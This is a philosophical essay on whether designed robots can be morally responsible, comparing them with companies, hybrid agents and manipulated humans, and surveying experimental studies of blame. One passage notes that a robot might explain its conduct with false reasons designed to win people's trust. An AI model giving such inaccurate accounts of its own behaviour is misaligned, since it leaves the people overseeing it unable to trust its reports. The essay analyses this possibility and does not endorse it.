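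In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies to Hakli and Mäkelä, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Gudmunsen considers several philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's and concludes that each allows a designed agent to be responsible, though some restrict the designer much more than others.

One can work out what the constraints would be from the views themselves, assuming that the robot has the other capacities that responsibility requires.

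| View | What the designer would have to do | The main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt and Watson | Build a robot that can reflect on its motives and stand behind them | Building the capacities |
| Mele's negative condition | Avoid suddenly reversing values for which the robot has become responsible | Updates that replace its values |
| Fischer | Let the robot learn from experience that others can fairly blame it, and leave its way of reasoning alone afterwards | Time, and a ban on later interference |
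| Waller | Avoid bringing about the particular acts in question on purpose | The tasks the robot exists to do |
| Deery and Nahmias | Leave enough open for the robot's reasoning to explain its acts better than the plan does | Customers who want predictable robots |
| Gudmunsen's *Agentless Sources* | Keep any agent's action from being the causal source of most of what the robot does | Open-ended evolution that nobody steers |

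A libertarian would add that the robot's choices must be undetermined, and on Pereboom's view nothing a designer did would be enough.

The paper and the thesis agree that design does not always rule out responsibility. In the thesis, Gudmunsen excuses Ernie, Plum and the artificial servants because somebody designed them, and defends a condition that explains why. Under that condition, no existing designed system is autonomous, including those produced by ordinary machine learning, and carefully managed evolution is the most promising way to design one that would be. The paper's conclusion does not depend on that condition. Someone who prefers Frankfurt's or Fischer's theory can also hold that designed agents can be responsible, and engineers would then have to meet far fewer requirements.

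Hakli and Mäkelä claimed in 2019 that no robot could be responsible, so one possible design of a responsible robot under each theory is enough to refute them, even if nobody would ever pay to build it. The differences between the theories would matter more to a company deciding how to build its next care robot. On Frankfurt's view, the company could choose all the robot's values in advance and still produce a responsible agent, while on the view in Gudmunsen's thesis, it might have to choose at random the simulated world in which the robot's ancestors evolved.

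## Companies as designed agents

Companies are designed agents too, at least in a broad sense. Founders create a company, give it a goal, and write rules for pursuing it. If a chemicals company dumps untreated waste in a river to save money, many people will blame the company itself, not only its managers. But if an agent that others made for their own ends can't be responsible, the company can't be to blame either. A defender of the design argument has to say that the people who blame the company are mistaken, or find something that companies have and robots lack.

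### A decision that nobody on the board supports

Companies are a useful test only if they really are agents. Talk of what a company wants might just be shorthand for what its managers want. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that it is not, and List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, gives an example. A firm's board is deciding whether to install a safety device. All its members agree that the firm should install the device if, and only if, the danger is serious, the device works and the firm can afford it. On a board of three, the opinions might be:

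| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Can the firm afford it? | Should the firm install it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board, voting on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the board votes on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one. The firm is then committed to installing a device that every member thinks it should not install. So the firm's view can differ from the majority's, and even from every member's.

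List adds that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals. He thinks this gives us a provisional reason to believe that they are agents, just as we believe in electromagnetic fields because physicists need them to explain what they observe. The pedestrians on a street don't form an agent, because treating them as one wouldn't help explain anything.

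Being an agent isn't enough for responsibility, since a dog is an agent too. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says a responsible agent needs knowledge, control, and the ability to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to those judgements. A company with an effective ethics committee might meet all three conditions. In *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, Pettit likewise argues that companies are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable", meaning roughly that other people can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back.

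List then applies the same conditions to machines. He describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can meet the conditions through its committees and voting rules, he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet them through its programs. A critic might object that a company responds to reasons only because its members do, and a machine has no members. List replies that it matters only whether the company responds to reasons, not how, and that a machine could do so in another way.

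He doesn't think a machine's origins rule out responsibility either. Parents greatly shape who their daughter becomes, but as an adult she is a separate agent, and they are not normally responsible for what she does. This is a good reason not to blame designers automatically for what their machines do. But parents don't usually choose their daughter's goals to suit a business plan, so the comparison doesn't show that design is harmless.

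### Courtenage's argument

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) accepts much of the parallel between companies and machines. For example, Courtenage concludes that a machine's lack of consciousness would not rule out its responsibility, because people blame and punish companies even though companies feel nothing. But Courtenage thinks the parallel fails when it comes to control.

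Courtenage begins by distinguishing between restricting someone's options and interfering with her ability to choose. Suppose a man secretly arranges for his neighbour to have only options that harm a third person, Zoe. If the neighbour empties Zoe's bank account because she wants to, she may still be to blame. But suppose the man instead tampers with the neighbour's mind so that she can't conceive of doing anything except harming Zoe. Courtenage judges that the neighbour then does not choose freely and is not responsible.

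The philosopher Robert Kane calls a related kind of interference "covert nonconstraining control". Nobody threatens or restrains the victim. She does just what she wants, but other people have secretly given her those wants so that she will do what *they* want. Kane used the idea to argue that acting on one's own desires is not enough for freedom, because it also matters where those desires came from. Courtenage applies it to design:

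1. A person under covert nonconstraining control is not responsible for what she does.
2. People create artificial agents to achieve some goal of their own, and they need assurance that the agent will pursue it.
3. To provide this assurance, a design must settle what the agent wants and how it chooses.
4. Design therefore affects an artificial agent in the same way that covert control affects a person.
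5. So an artificial agent is not responsible unless its will is partly independent of its design.
6. A company's will is partly independent, because it depends on the wills of its members, whom the founders did not design.
7. A machine has no such members, and its will depends entirely on its design.
8. Therefore, companies can be responsible and machines cannot.

Directors who care about the environment can give their company new environmental goals, but a facial recognition system can't come to disagree with the method and stop classifying faces.

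Unlike Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, this one depends on the designers being agents with aims. It therefore gives a clearer reason to treat engineers differently from evolution. But it also makes the comparison with covert control harder to defend, because Kane's controllers get the behaviour they want and designers may not. Courtenage discusses Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who believes that a girl in her care will recover if a certain construction machine is destroyed. To destroy it, Klara must give up some of the fluid she needs to function. Courtenage concludes that she would not be responsible for doing so, because her reasons for choosing come from her design. But her makers presumably did not want her to damage herself and sabotage building equipment, so although her action may be an effect of their design, they do not control it as Kane's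 controllers do.

Victims of covert control also don't know they are being controlled. Courtenage says machines are unaware of their design, but an engineer could let the care robot read its own specification. If secrecy is part of what excuses Kane's victims, a robot that had read its specification would have a weaker excuse. If secrecy doesn't matter, the robot's only excuse is that other people gave it its wants, and critics of the design argument deny that this is enough.

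### Do the members' wills make the difference?

Courtenage's explanation of why companies escape relies on *supervenience*. A company's decisions supervene on its members if the decisions could not have been different without some difference in the members. A machine's decisions don't supervene on anybody. Its developers can rewrite it and its users can give it instructions, but Courtenage says they are only associated with the machine, not part of it. Courtenage also holds that the directors' power to change a company's policies results from the company's freedom rather than creating it. So giving developers the same power over a machine would not make the machine free.

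List agrees that people constitute companies but usually only cause machines to exist, and he draws nearly the opposite lesson. A company's actions supervene on what its members do, so one might suspect that the company is nothing more than its members. List and Pettit needed examples like the board vote to answer that suspicion. The suspicion doesn't arise for a machine that works without human participation, so List thinks a machine's lack of members makes it easier to see the machine as an agent in its own right.

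A thought experiment suggests that having free people as parts cannot be what makes a designed agent responsible. Suppose engineers replace the care robot's processor with thousands of clerks who work through its program by hand, fast enough to keep up, and radio the results to its body. Every clerk is free to resign. The robot's decisions now supervene on what free people do, but it still has exactly the goals its makers gave it. If the robot was not responsible when it ran on a processor, it's hard to believe that the clerks make it responsible.

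Courtenage could answer that the members' values must influence what the whole agent aims at, as the directors' values do and the clerks' don't. This is a better account of the exception, but it no longer covers every company. Suppose a founder writes a charter that permanently fixes a company's only goal, and the staff apply it conscientiously whatever they think of it. They could refuse, but so could the clerks. Such a company should be excused along with the robot, even though it has human members like any other company.

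Courtenage might instead say that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and that even this company is not *completely* under its founder's control. But this does not fit the usual examples of manipulation. The psychologists who gave kind Sally a killer's values did not change her memory or her dislike of her neighbour, and many people still excuse her. If partial manipulation can excuse Sally, it might also excuse a company whose founder chose most of its values.

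The revised exception also makes it harder to dismiss the robot's users. Suppose the nurses on a ward vote every Monday on what the care robot should prioritize, and it adopts the result. Their values then affect its goals about as much as the directors' values affect their company's goals. If Courtenage replies that the nurses are just more people controlling the robot from outside, it is unclear why the same is not true of the directors and their company.

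Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations*, argues that companies can have freedom that does not come from their members. Hess answers the objection that companies are puppets of outside forces by arguing that they act from their own "actional springs", a phrase from Ishtiyaque Haji. Haji had doubted that group agents could be the ultimate originators of what they do, but List does not require this of humans either. On Hess's view, the firm with the safety device can be responsible for installing it even though no member thought it should. This is an advantage over Courtenage's account, which would have to trace the firm's freedom to people who all opposed the result. But a robot might also act from its own goals and respond to reasons, so anyone who defends companies this way has little basis for excusing robots just because they are designed.

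### Mäkelä: the members are in control

A defender of the design argument can avoid all these difficulties by denying that companies are responsible. Pekka Mäkelä took this position before he began to write about robots. In his doctoral thesis, *Collective Responsibility* (2013), he grants for the sake of argument that some groups are agents, but argues that it would still be unfair to hold them responsible in their own right. Children are agents too, and it is unfair to hold them morally responsible. When a group does wrong, its members may be to blame, separately or jointly.

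Hakli and Mäkelä summarise the reasoning in their 2016 paper. The members create a group for a purpose of their own, which becomes the core of the group's values. They also set up its decision-making procedure, which serves as its power of critical reflection, and even arrange for its opinions to differ from theirs. On this view, the vote on the safety device doesn't show that the firm has a mind of its own, because the members chose a voting rule that can produce such results and had reasons to want it. A group can also act only through its members' intentional actions, which remain under the members' control.

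So Courtenage thinks that members' influence preserves a company's responsibility, whereas Mäkelä thinks that the same influence removes it. Mäkelä's view avoids the puzzle of how one agent could become free by depending on the free will of others. It is most convincing for a small club whose founders still run it, and less convincing for an old company with thousands of employees who had no say in its purpose. List cites a report that Exxon made accurate climate predictions in the 1970s and 1980s and then spent decades publicly disparaging such science. Many of the people involved have since left, but most people would still hold the company responsible. List thinks that members are responsible for a group's act only if they played certain roles, such as knowingly carrying it out, authorising it or designing the organisation. Someone who unwittingly processed the paperwork may have contributed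 to a wrong without controlling it in any relevant sense.

The common practice of blaming companies may not show that they are morally responsible. People may boycott a polluter to make it change, or fine it because it has money, without deciding whether it deserves blame. Courtenage admits that the moral responsibility of companies seems to rest largely on consensus, with no clear way to verify it. This makes it easier for Mäkelä to reject the practice. It also weakens List's case for parity, because the resemblance between machines and companies will not persuade someone who doubts that companies are responsible.

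Other positions are more moderate. Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016), in *Group Agents and Their Responsibility*, allow that some groups are agents in a functional sense, but not literally, since they lack "intrinsic" mental states like those of their members. Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, argues that a group can be an appropriate target of moral feelings without being a moral agent, because it can hold and express its own moral position. If so, blaming companies makes sense even if Mäkelä is right that they are not moral agents. A robot that could hold and express its own moral positions might then be a fitting target of blame too.

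Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge that Mäkelä's argument does not fully apply to robots. Groups always remain under their members' control, but a robot can eventually act without continuous human control. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore use Mele's account of compelled attitudes to make a separate argument about robots. Together, the two arguments imply that neither companies nor robots can be responsible, but for different reasons, since a company's members still control it while a robot's makers may have stopped controlling it long ago.

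### Hybrids of people and robots

Suppose a nurse and a care robot lift a patient together and drop her. The philosopher Christian Neuhäuser has suggested that people and machines can form *hybrid agents*, collective agents that as a whole meet the conditions for moral agency. The robot, as a relatively autonomous part, would then carry some of the responsibility even if it could not be fully responsible alone.

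In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä say that if robots cannot be moral agents, the robot does not have even this partial share. This seems right if responsibility requires moral agency. A burglar and his lookout can share the blame for a burglary because both are moral agents, but the burglar's crowbar can't share it, however useful it was. Anyone who thinks that a designed robot can be a moral agent, though, has no reason to deny it a share of the blame.

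Hakli and Mäkelä also deny that the hybrid as a whole could be responsible. Courtenage's view seems to imply that it could, since a hybrid has at least one member whose will nobody designed. But a company might replace its hundred employees with machines, one by one. If only total control by a design excuses an agent, the company can still be responsible when a single employee is left, but not after she retires. More plausibly, its responsibility fades as people's values influence its actions less. Courtenage could accept this, having already conceded that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

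### Devices that extend a person

Hakli and Mäkelä returned to combinations of people and machines in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025), which discusses AI devices that take over part of their user's thinking. The paper distinguishes a collective made up of a person and a machine from a single person whom a machine extends. In the second case, the device is not autonomous, so the person and the device do not collaborate as colleagues would.

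In one of their hypothetical cases, Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she can't choose freely in some situations. A smart shirt improves her impulse control, and with it she becomes a responsible agent in those situations. In another, Lisa is depressed and knows what she ought to do but can't bring herself to start. A pump detects such moments and releases chemicals that raise her motivation, so she too may become responsible in those moments.

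By contrast, Telakivi and colleagues conclude that two other devices harm their users' moral agency. Reko uses an assistant to plan his busy days, but it gradually takes over his decisions until his choices come from the device rather than from him. Jari buys a memory enhancer that begins to supply vivid false memories, and he can no longer reason properly about what he should do.

Mari's case seems to conflict with Hakli and Mäkelä's 2016 claim that engineering the property on which an agent's responsibility depends is enough to undermine that responsibility. Engineers built the shirt that gives Mari her self-control, yet she becomes responsible because of it. The most natural way to reconcile the two papers is to say that engineered capacities don't undermine responsibility as long as the agent's values are her own. Mari's shirt helps her act on her own values, and Lisa's pump strengthens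 her motivation to do what she had already judged right. A new robot, however, has no values of its own for its engineered capacities to serve.

Telakivi and colleagues also notice that they treat the two kinds of case differently. They are willing to count Mari's shirt as part of the agent, but they describe Reko as an agent whom a device suppresses from outside. They defend this by starting from the moral agent and treating whatever capacities make it a moral agent as its own. Applied to a robot, this principle would make its engineered self-control and moral reasoning its own. It might even cover the robot's first goal, since Hakli and Mäkelä argued in 2016 that a robot without a goal would not act at all. They could reply that the principle concerns capacities and that a goal is not a capacity. Their objection to robot responsibility would then depend only on where the robot's goals came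 from, not on how its other abilities were engineered.

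## What a robot's likeness to humans shows

Nobody can tell where a robot's goals came from just by watching it work. A visitor to a nursing home might see a care robot with a kind face speak gently to a patient and slow down when she winces, and conclude that the robot is as responsible for its conduct as the nurse beside it. Whether this conclusion is reasonable depends on what the robot's looks and behaviour are evidence of, and on whether responsibility also requires something they can't reveal.

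### Looks, behaviour and capacities

A human face is a reliable sign of a human mind because the two have nearly always come together. But a robot's makers choose its face separately from its mind, so the face mainly shows what they thought customers would like. People still respond to such features. Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, remarks that a missile with an angry face painted on it seems to hunt its target rather than just track it.

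Behaviour is better evidence, because some behaviour is hard to produce without the relevant capacities. A robot that comforts one frightened patient might be playing a recording, but that could not explain how it comforts hundreds of patients in ways that suit each of them, including one who is frightened of the robot. Unusual situations are the best tests, because the robot's makers are less likely to have prepared a response.

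A robot's explanations of its own behavior call for more caution. Champagne points out that a robot can perform a task by one set of principles and cite another when it explains itself, because engineers may design its explanations to win people's trust. Suppose the care robot says it slowed down because the patient was in pain, but its battery was also low. A nurse could check whether it slows down for patients in pain when its battery is full, and for comfortable patients when its battery is low. If only the battery affects whether it slows down, the explanation was false.

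A machine's origins can also affect how much we can learn from its behaviour. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* notes that language models imitate human verbal behaviour with great sophistication, but that their behaviour derives causally from ours. Remorse is usually the best explanation for a nurse's apology, but a model trained on human apologies could produce the same words by imitation, so its words are weaker evidence of remorse. An agent's history therefore matters even if responsibility depends only on its present make-up, because the history affects what we should infer about that make-up.

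Hakli and Mäkelä set this doubt aside by supposing that the robot really has the capacities, so they disagree with Frankfurt about whether those capacities are enough for moral responsibility.

### The behavioural view

We infer another person's understanding and concern from what she says and does, rather than observing them directly, and we praise or blame her accordingly. According to the behavioural view, we should apply the same standard to machines and treat a robot as a responsible person if it acts like one. Sullins's account of robots as moral agents comes close to this view, because its requirements mostly concern how the robot behaves and how people have to explain its behaviour.

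On the modest version of this view, behaviour is good evidence of responsibility. On the bold version, people's responses make someone responsible. Tigard describes, but does not fully endorse, a position like the bold version, on which holding someone responsible comes before their being responsible.

Champagne argues against the bold version with a story about a tourist in China. Officials wrongly accuse the tourist of spying and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. The tourist truthfully says "I don't know", which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame the tourist. But their blame can't make the tourist guilty, any more than it can make the tourist know where the briefcase is.

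This objection to the bold version is convincing, but defenders of the modest version can agree that the tourist is innocent, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Champagne adds that robots, like the tourist, lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy. That may be true of present robots, but the story gives no reason to think it is true of a robot with every human capacity.

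Champagne also gives the example of a woman who worked as a nurse in Quebec for 20 years before officials discovered that she was an impostor. A search found no evidence that she had a nursing degree. Champagne thinks the alarm this caused shows that people care whether someone really is what she appears to be, even if she does the job well. The example may seem to support the design argument, because the woman lacked the right history.

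But being a nurse is a status that an authority grants to people who have completed certain training. Moral responsibility does not seem to be granted in this way. If the impostor had carelessly injured a patient, nobody would have accepted her lack of a degree as an excuse.

### Hidden histories

A defender of the design argument can accept that behaviour is good evidence of capacities but deny that it is enough to show that a robot is responsible. If brainwashing makes Beth less responsible than Ann, no test of Beth's present behaviour will reveal this, and the same may be true of a robot.

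We rarely know the histories of the people we blame. A nurse who blames a colleague for mocking a patient does not first ask whether the colleague grew up in a cult or whether scientists altered his brain. If we can fairly blame people without checking their pasts, it seems unfair to require robots to have a history free of such manipulation.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because we can presume that a stranger has an ordinary past. If scientists had secretly replaced the values of one adult in a million, someone who ignored this possibility would very rarely blame a person wrongly as a result. But we can't presume that a robot has an ordinary past, because everyone knows that it has makers. If design excuses an agent, we already know the relevant fact about every robot. Our ignorance of other people's histories explains why we may blame them without investigating, but it doesn't show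 that nothing in those histories could excuse them.

The answer works better when an observer cannot tell whether a stranger is a robot. An observer who accepts the design argument would then have to estimate how likely it is that the stranger was designed. If half the adults in a city were robots that looked and acted human, the observer might need to check whether someone was a robot, for example with an X-ray, before blaming them.

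Compulsion, which Hakli and Mäkelä's own argument relies on, is also easier to detect than it first appears. The only part that concerns the past is who made an attitude hard to shed. Whether the agent can shed it depends on the agent's present abilities, and behaviour is evidence of those, as when a robot gives up obedience after finding good reasons against it.

### Two indistinguishable adults

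Ruth and Tess are nurses. Ruth had an ordinary birth and childhood. Five years ago, engineers built Tess from a complete record of Ruth's body and mind, giving her Ruth's values, abilities and memories, including memories of a childhood that Tess never had. Their lives since then have been so similar that their characters still match. Only an X-ray could tell them apart, and Tess doesn't know she was built. Suppose also that Tess is conscious. This morning, on different wards, each impatiently gripped a patient's arm, knowing it would hurt.

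| View | Ruth | Tess | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural view | To blame | To blame | They behave in the same way |
| Frankfurt, Watson and Talbert | To blame | To blame | Their present attitudes and abilities are the same |
| Mele's negative condition | Can be to blame | Can be to blame | Nobody has reversed values for which either was responsible |
| Fischer | Can be to blame | Can be to blame | Tess has had five years to learn that others can fairly blame her |
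| Deery and Nahmias | Can be to blame | Can be to blame | Tess's makers did not plan the injury |
| Argument from compulsion | Excused if her impatience comes from a compelled attitude | Excused on the same condition | They are equally able to shed their attitudes |
| Design Hypothesis | Can be to blame | Not to blame | Engineers designed Tess |
| Courtenage | Can be to blame | Not to blame | Tess's will depends on her design |
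| Libertarians | To blame only if her choice was open | To blame only if her choice was open | A free choice must be undetermined |
| Pereboom | Does not deserve blame | Does not deserve blame | Factors beyond their control produced their actions |

Most of these views therefore treat the two women alike. The argument from compulsion could excuse Tess but not Ruth in one situation. Suppose that at twenty Ruth deliberately made herself so ambitious that she can no longer weaken her ambition. Her ambition is not compelled, because she brought this about herself. Tess has the same ambition and remembers the same effort, but she never made that effort, so her ambition is compelled. This difference would disappear if Ruth had simply grown up with the attitude, or if Tess had strengthened the ambition herself after she was built.

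Suppose Tess sees an X-ray of herself just as she is about to apologise to her patient. If the Design Hypothesis is true, she has learned that she isn't to blame, and she may regret the injury only as one regrets an accident. This is hard to accept, because she remembers choosing to grip the arm, knew that it would hurt, and still thinks it was wrong. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that people sometimes discover excuses. A woman who learns that someone drugged her before she lost her temper may rightly feel less guilty. But the drug made that woman act out of character, whereas Tess's impatience was entirely in character.

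The case can't prove the Design Hypothesis false, because its defenders will say that Tess is excused for her character itself. But it does show how much their view depends on her origin alone. Ruth and Tess were equally indifferent to a patient's pain, and neither could have noticed anything about herself this morning that would show whether she was the one to blame.

### How people judge robots

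People's judgements of robots do not depend on the robots' looks in any simple way. In 2016, Malle and Scheutz tested the effect of appearance in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* with a dilemma set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash and kill them unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants read that a repairman, a repair robot or an AI system had to decide what to do. The text about the robot was always the same, but some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one.

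The first experiment had 633 participants, who rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible. Those who read neutral wording blamed the human more for diverting the train (47.9 on average) than for doing nothing (27.8), but blamed the mechanical robot less for diverting it (24.0) than for doing nothing (31.4). People judged the humanoid robot more like the human, blaming it about 10 points more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

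This might mean that people apply human standards to a robot that looks human, but the evidence is weak. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the pattern. The pattern returned in a third, with 423 people and a slightly different dilemma, but the difference between the human and the mechanical robot fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Many participants also refused to blame artificial agents at all: 35.5% in the first experiment, 32.5% in the second and 23% in the third.

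A broader comparison also suggests that looking human isn't decisive. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults each rate about half of a set of 26 entities that included 14 AI systems. They measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome, then averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

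An adult human scored 94.28 for moral agency, and a plate scored 9.33. Among the AI systems, a Tesla self-driving car scored highest, at 54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, at 23.20. Sophia, a humanoid robot with a human-like face, scored lower than the car. The scores also didn't simply follow perceived intelligence. People rated Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, the best of the AI systems at planning and self-control, but gave it a relatively low score for moral agency.

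Perhaps the car scored highest because cars can kill people. Answers to the question about how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone could easily reflect this danger as well as beliefs about responsibility. A score of 54.58 therefore doesn't mean people think a car is just over half as responsible as a human.

Other experiments have kept the action the same and changed who performs it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story in which Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted it and nobody was harmed.

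Jarvis's knowledge affected people's judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. People judged the action about equally wrong whoever performed it, and were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" of the pollution as that the human did. They blamed the company about as much as the human, but blamed the robot somewhat less in most versions. Oddly, when the robot knew of the pollution, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may prompt people to look for a human who is really responsible. If so, the robot's low blame ratings may reflect beliefs about the humans in the story as well as about the robot.

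### Do people care about feelings or programming?

Experiments with robots that behave exactly like people test the behavioural view more directly. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, asked 324 students to imagine either humans or robots that only an X-ray could distinguish from humans. In the scenarios, one yelps when a car door shuts on its hand, another apologises for spilling water on someone, and another gently frees a dog's trapped paw. Although the behaviour was the same, the students attributed much less free will and moral responsibility to the robots than to the humans. Their average ratings of the robots were near the middle of the scale, so they seem to have been unsure.

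This study also varied the explanation of the robots' behavior. Some students read that the robots learned from their interactions and changed over time. Others read that the robots came with all the information they needed to behave appropriately in any situation. Which description they read made no discernible difference to any of the ratings, including those for free will and responsibility.

That result counts against the view that people excuse robots because of their programming. But humans had built the robots in both stories, so the comparison did not test the effect of design itself. The stories also differed in how the robots acquired information, such as a language, and did not say who had chosen the robots' values. Nahmias and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people already picture robots as fully programmed and a few sentences do not change this.

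Feelings seem to matter more. Scientific American describes a study by Bryce Huebner in which people were willing to say that a robot that acted just like a human believed that triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. Nahmias and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Joshua Shepherd told people about Sal, a humanoid robot that finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. People tended to hold Sal responsible if they read that such robots were conscious, and tended not to if they read that the robots felt nothing.

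Nahmias and colleagues followed this up with 278 students. Students who read that the robots were conscious attributed slightly more free will to them than students who read that they were not, but no more moral responsibility. The study therefore did not reproduce Shepherd's finding about responsibility. The difference in free will ratings seemed to depend on whether students thought the robots could feel emotions, including guilt and pride. Believing that the robots could experience sounds and smells made no further difference. Nahmias and colleagues propose that free agents must be able to care about what they do, and that nothing can matter to an agent that feels nothing.

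If most people think this way, they have a reason to excuse present robots that is unrelated to their design. That reason would not apply to Hakli and Mäkelä's imagined robot, which can feel. Dennett would resist it even for robots that feel nothing. In a passage quoted by Nahmias and colleagues, he suggests that creatures without consciousness could still evaluate themselves rationally and respond to reasons, and that freedom may depend on these abilities.

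### Experiments on manipulated people

Studies of manipulated humans avoid the problem that people doubt whether robots have feelings. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, each with 480 participants, on which features of manipulation lead people to excuse its victims. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he kills a man named Cedric by deliberately knocking a table into him, as the tourist planned. In a comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman intentionally kills Cedric while avoiding the splash.

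Murray and Lombrozo averaged ratings of the killer's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role on a scale from 1 to 7. Across their stories, the average was 3.52 for killers whom someone had fully manipulated and 5.74 for killers whose actions had a non-human cause such as the pigeon. Later experiments added the features of manipulation one at a time. The ratings did not change significantly when the first cause was a human, when that person acted intentionally, or when she foresaw what the killer would do. The table gives the killer's average rating in the three experiments that came closest to full manipulation.

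| What the experiment varied | Rating without this feature | Rating with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first person intends the killer's action, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The first person also intends the death, and brings it about by changing the killer's surroundings | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The first person brings the death about by bypassing the killer's own mental processes, instead of by changing his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

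Bypassing had by far the largest effect. This fits the cases of Beth and Sally but applies less clearly to a new robot, which has no reasoning to bypass when its engineers install its first values.

In *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) also found that a history of manipulation matters to many people when they judge responsibility. Across three experiments, a substantial number of participants did not hold manipulated agents responsible. In one comparison, 58% of those who read that someone had manipulated a woman named Sally denied that she was responsible, compared with 2.9% of those who read a version without manipulation.

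People are less ready to excuse someone whose character was planned from the start. For example, most of Cova's participants still held Bill responsible for killing his aunt even though a goddess had designed him. The difference between this result and the one about Sally fits the distinction many philosophers draw between replacing a character and creating one. However, the studies used different questions, so their results cannot be compared exactly.

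Some of Cova's participants also seem to have rejected part of the story. In the story, Bill was as rational and self-controlled as other people, but 18% of those who read about the designed killer agreed that he had no control over the killing, compared with 1% of those who read about the ordinary one. The 18% may have excused Bill because they thought design had damaged his self-control, not because they thought design excuses someone whose self-control is intact.

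An experiment by Sripada, which Cova describes, shows how much such assumptions matter. In the story, a scientist raises an orphan named Bill to hate a certain woman, and Bill eventually kills her. People held him less responsible than a version of Bill on whom the scientist never carried out the plan. But they held him more responsible when they read that he had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about his victim and had hopes and values like anyone else. A majority then said that he killed her of his own free will. The added text also described Bill as "not a robot who simply does as others instruct", using "robot" to mean an agent with no mind of its own. People who read about a robot in an experiment may understand the word the same way.

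It is less clear whether people care that another agent did the shaping, rather than something without intentions. Murray and Lombrozo report a study by Adam Feltz in which a brain tumour reduced people's ratings of responsibility less than an intentional manipulator did. But *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* cites work by Gunnar Björnsson in which an infection reduced such ratings just as much as a manipulator did.

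The same paper reports another experiment, on whether it matters that the agent is unusual. Its 273 participants read about Katie, who decides to kill a man named Plum. Either her upbringing or her past together with the laws of nature determined what she did, and the versions also varied in whether this was true only of Katie or of everyone. Average ratings of her responsibility and free will were 4.83 out of 7 when she was the only one and 5.67 when everyone was like her. It made no significant difference whether the cause was her upbringing or the laws of nature.

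A robot among humans is in the same position as the Katie who differs from everybody else. People might therefore excuse it partly because its origin is unusual, and might excuse it less if they lived among many robots. But the number of other agents with a similar origin does not seem to be a good reason for or against blaming this one. If Tess is to blame for hurting her patient, being the only nurse built by engineers does not make her blameless.

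### What judgements are evidence of

Stuart and Kneer accept that people could be mistaken about machines. Showing that people blame robots, or refuse to, would therefore not settle whether robots are blameworthy.

Experiments can still test claims about what people find intuitive. If most people hold agents like Ernie responsible, intuition gives the zygote argument less support than it seemed to. The experiments also suggest that the common view that robots are not moral agents may stem more from doubts that robots have feelings than from beliefs about their design.

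None of these experiments, however, compared a built adult with a born one while making sure that participants saw the two as otherwise equal. Researchers could do this by having some participants read about Ruth and others about Tess, then asking both groups whether the nurse could feel, control herself and change her values. A third group could read about a nurse just like Tess whom lightning had produced by chance. If people blamed Tess less than Ruth even when they rated the two nurses' capacities the same, that would be good evidence that they think origin matters. If they also blamed Tess less than the nurse made by lightning, that would suggest they care about designers in particular.

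Even then, a defender of the design argument could say that people who blamed Tess had overlooked what her makers did to her, and a critic could say that people who excused her were prejudiced against machines. Deciding between them would still require a reason why an origin that leaves no trace in Tess's abilities should make her less to blame than Ruth.

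## Blaming the robot, blaming its makers

If a care robot breaks a patient's arm, the ward manager has to decide whether to reprimand the robot, send it for repair, complain to the manufacturer or do all three. She has to do this even though philosophers disagree about how design affects responsibility. A reprimand might make sense even if the robot is not to blame, because holding someone responsible is different from their being responsible.

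### Being responsible and holding responsible

A thief who dies undetected was responsible for his thefts, though nobody ever held him responsible. A father who tells off his two-year-old for biting treats her as if she were to blame. She isn't, but he may be right to do it, because this is how she will learn not to bite. So the good effects of holding an agent responsible can sometimes justify it even when the agent is not responsible.

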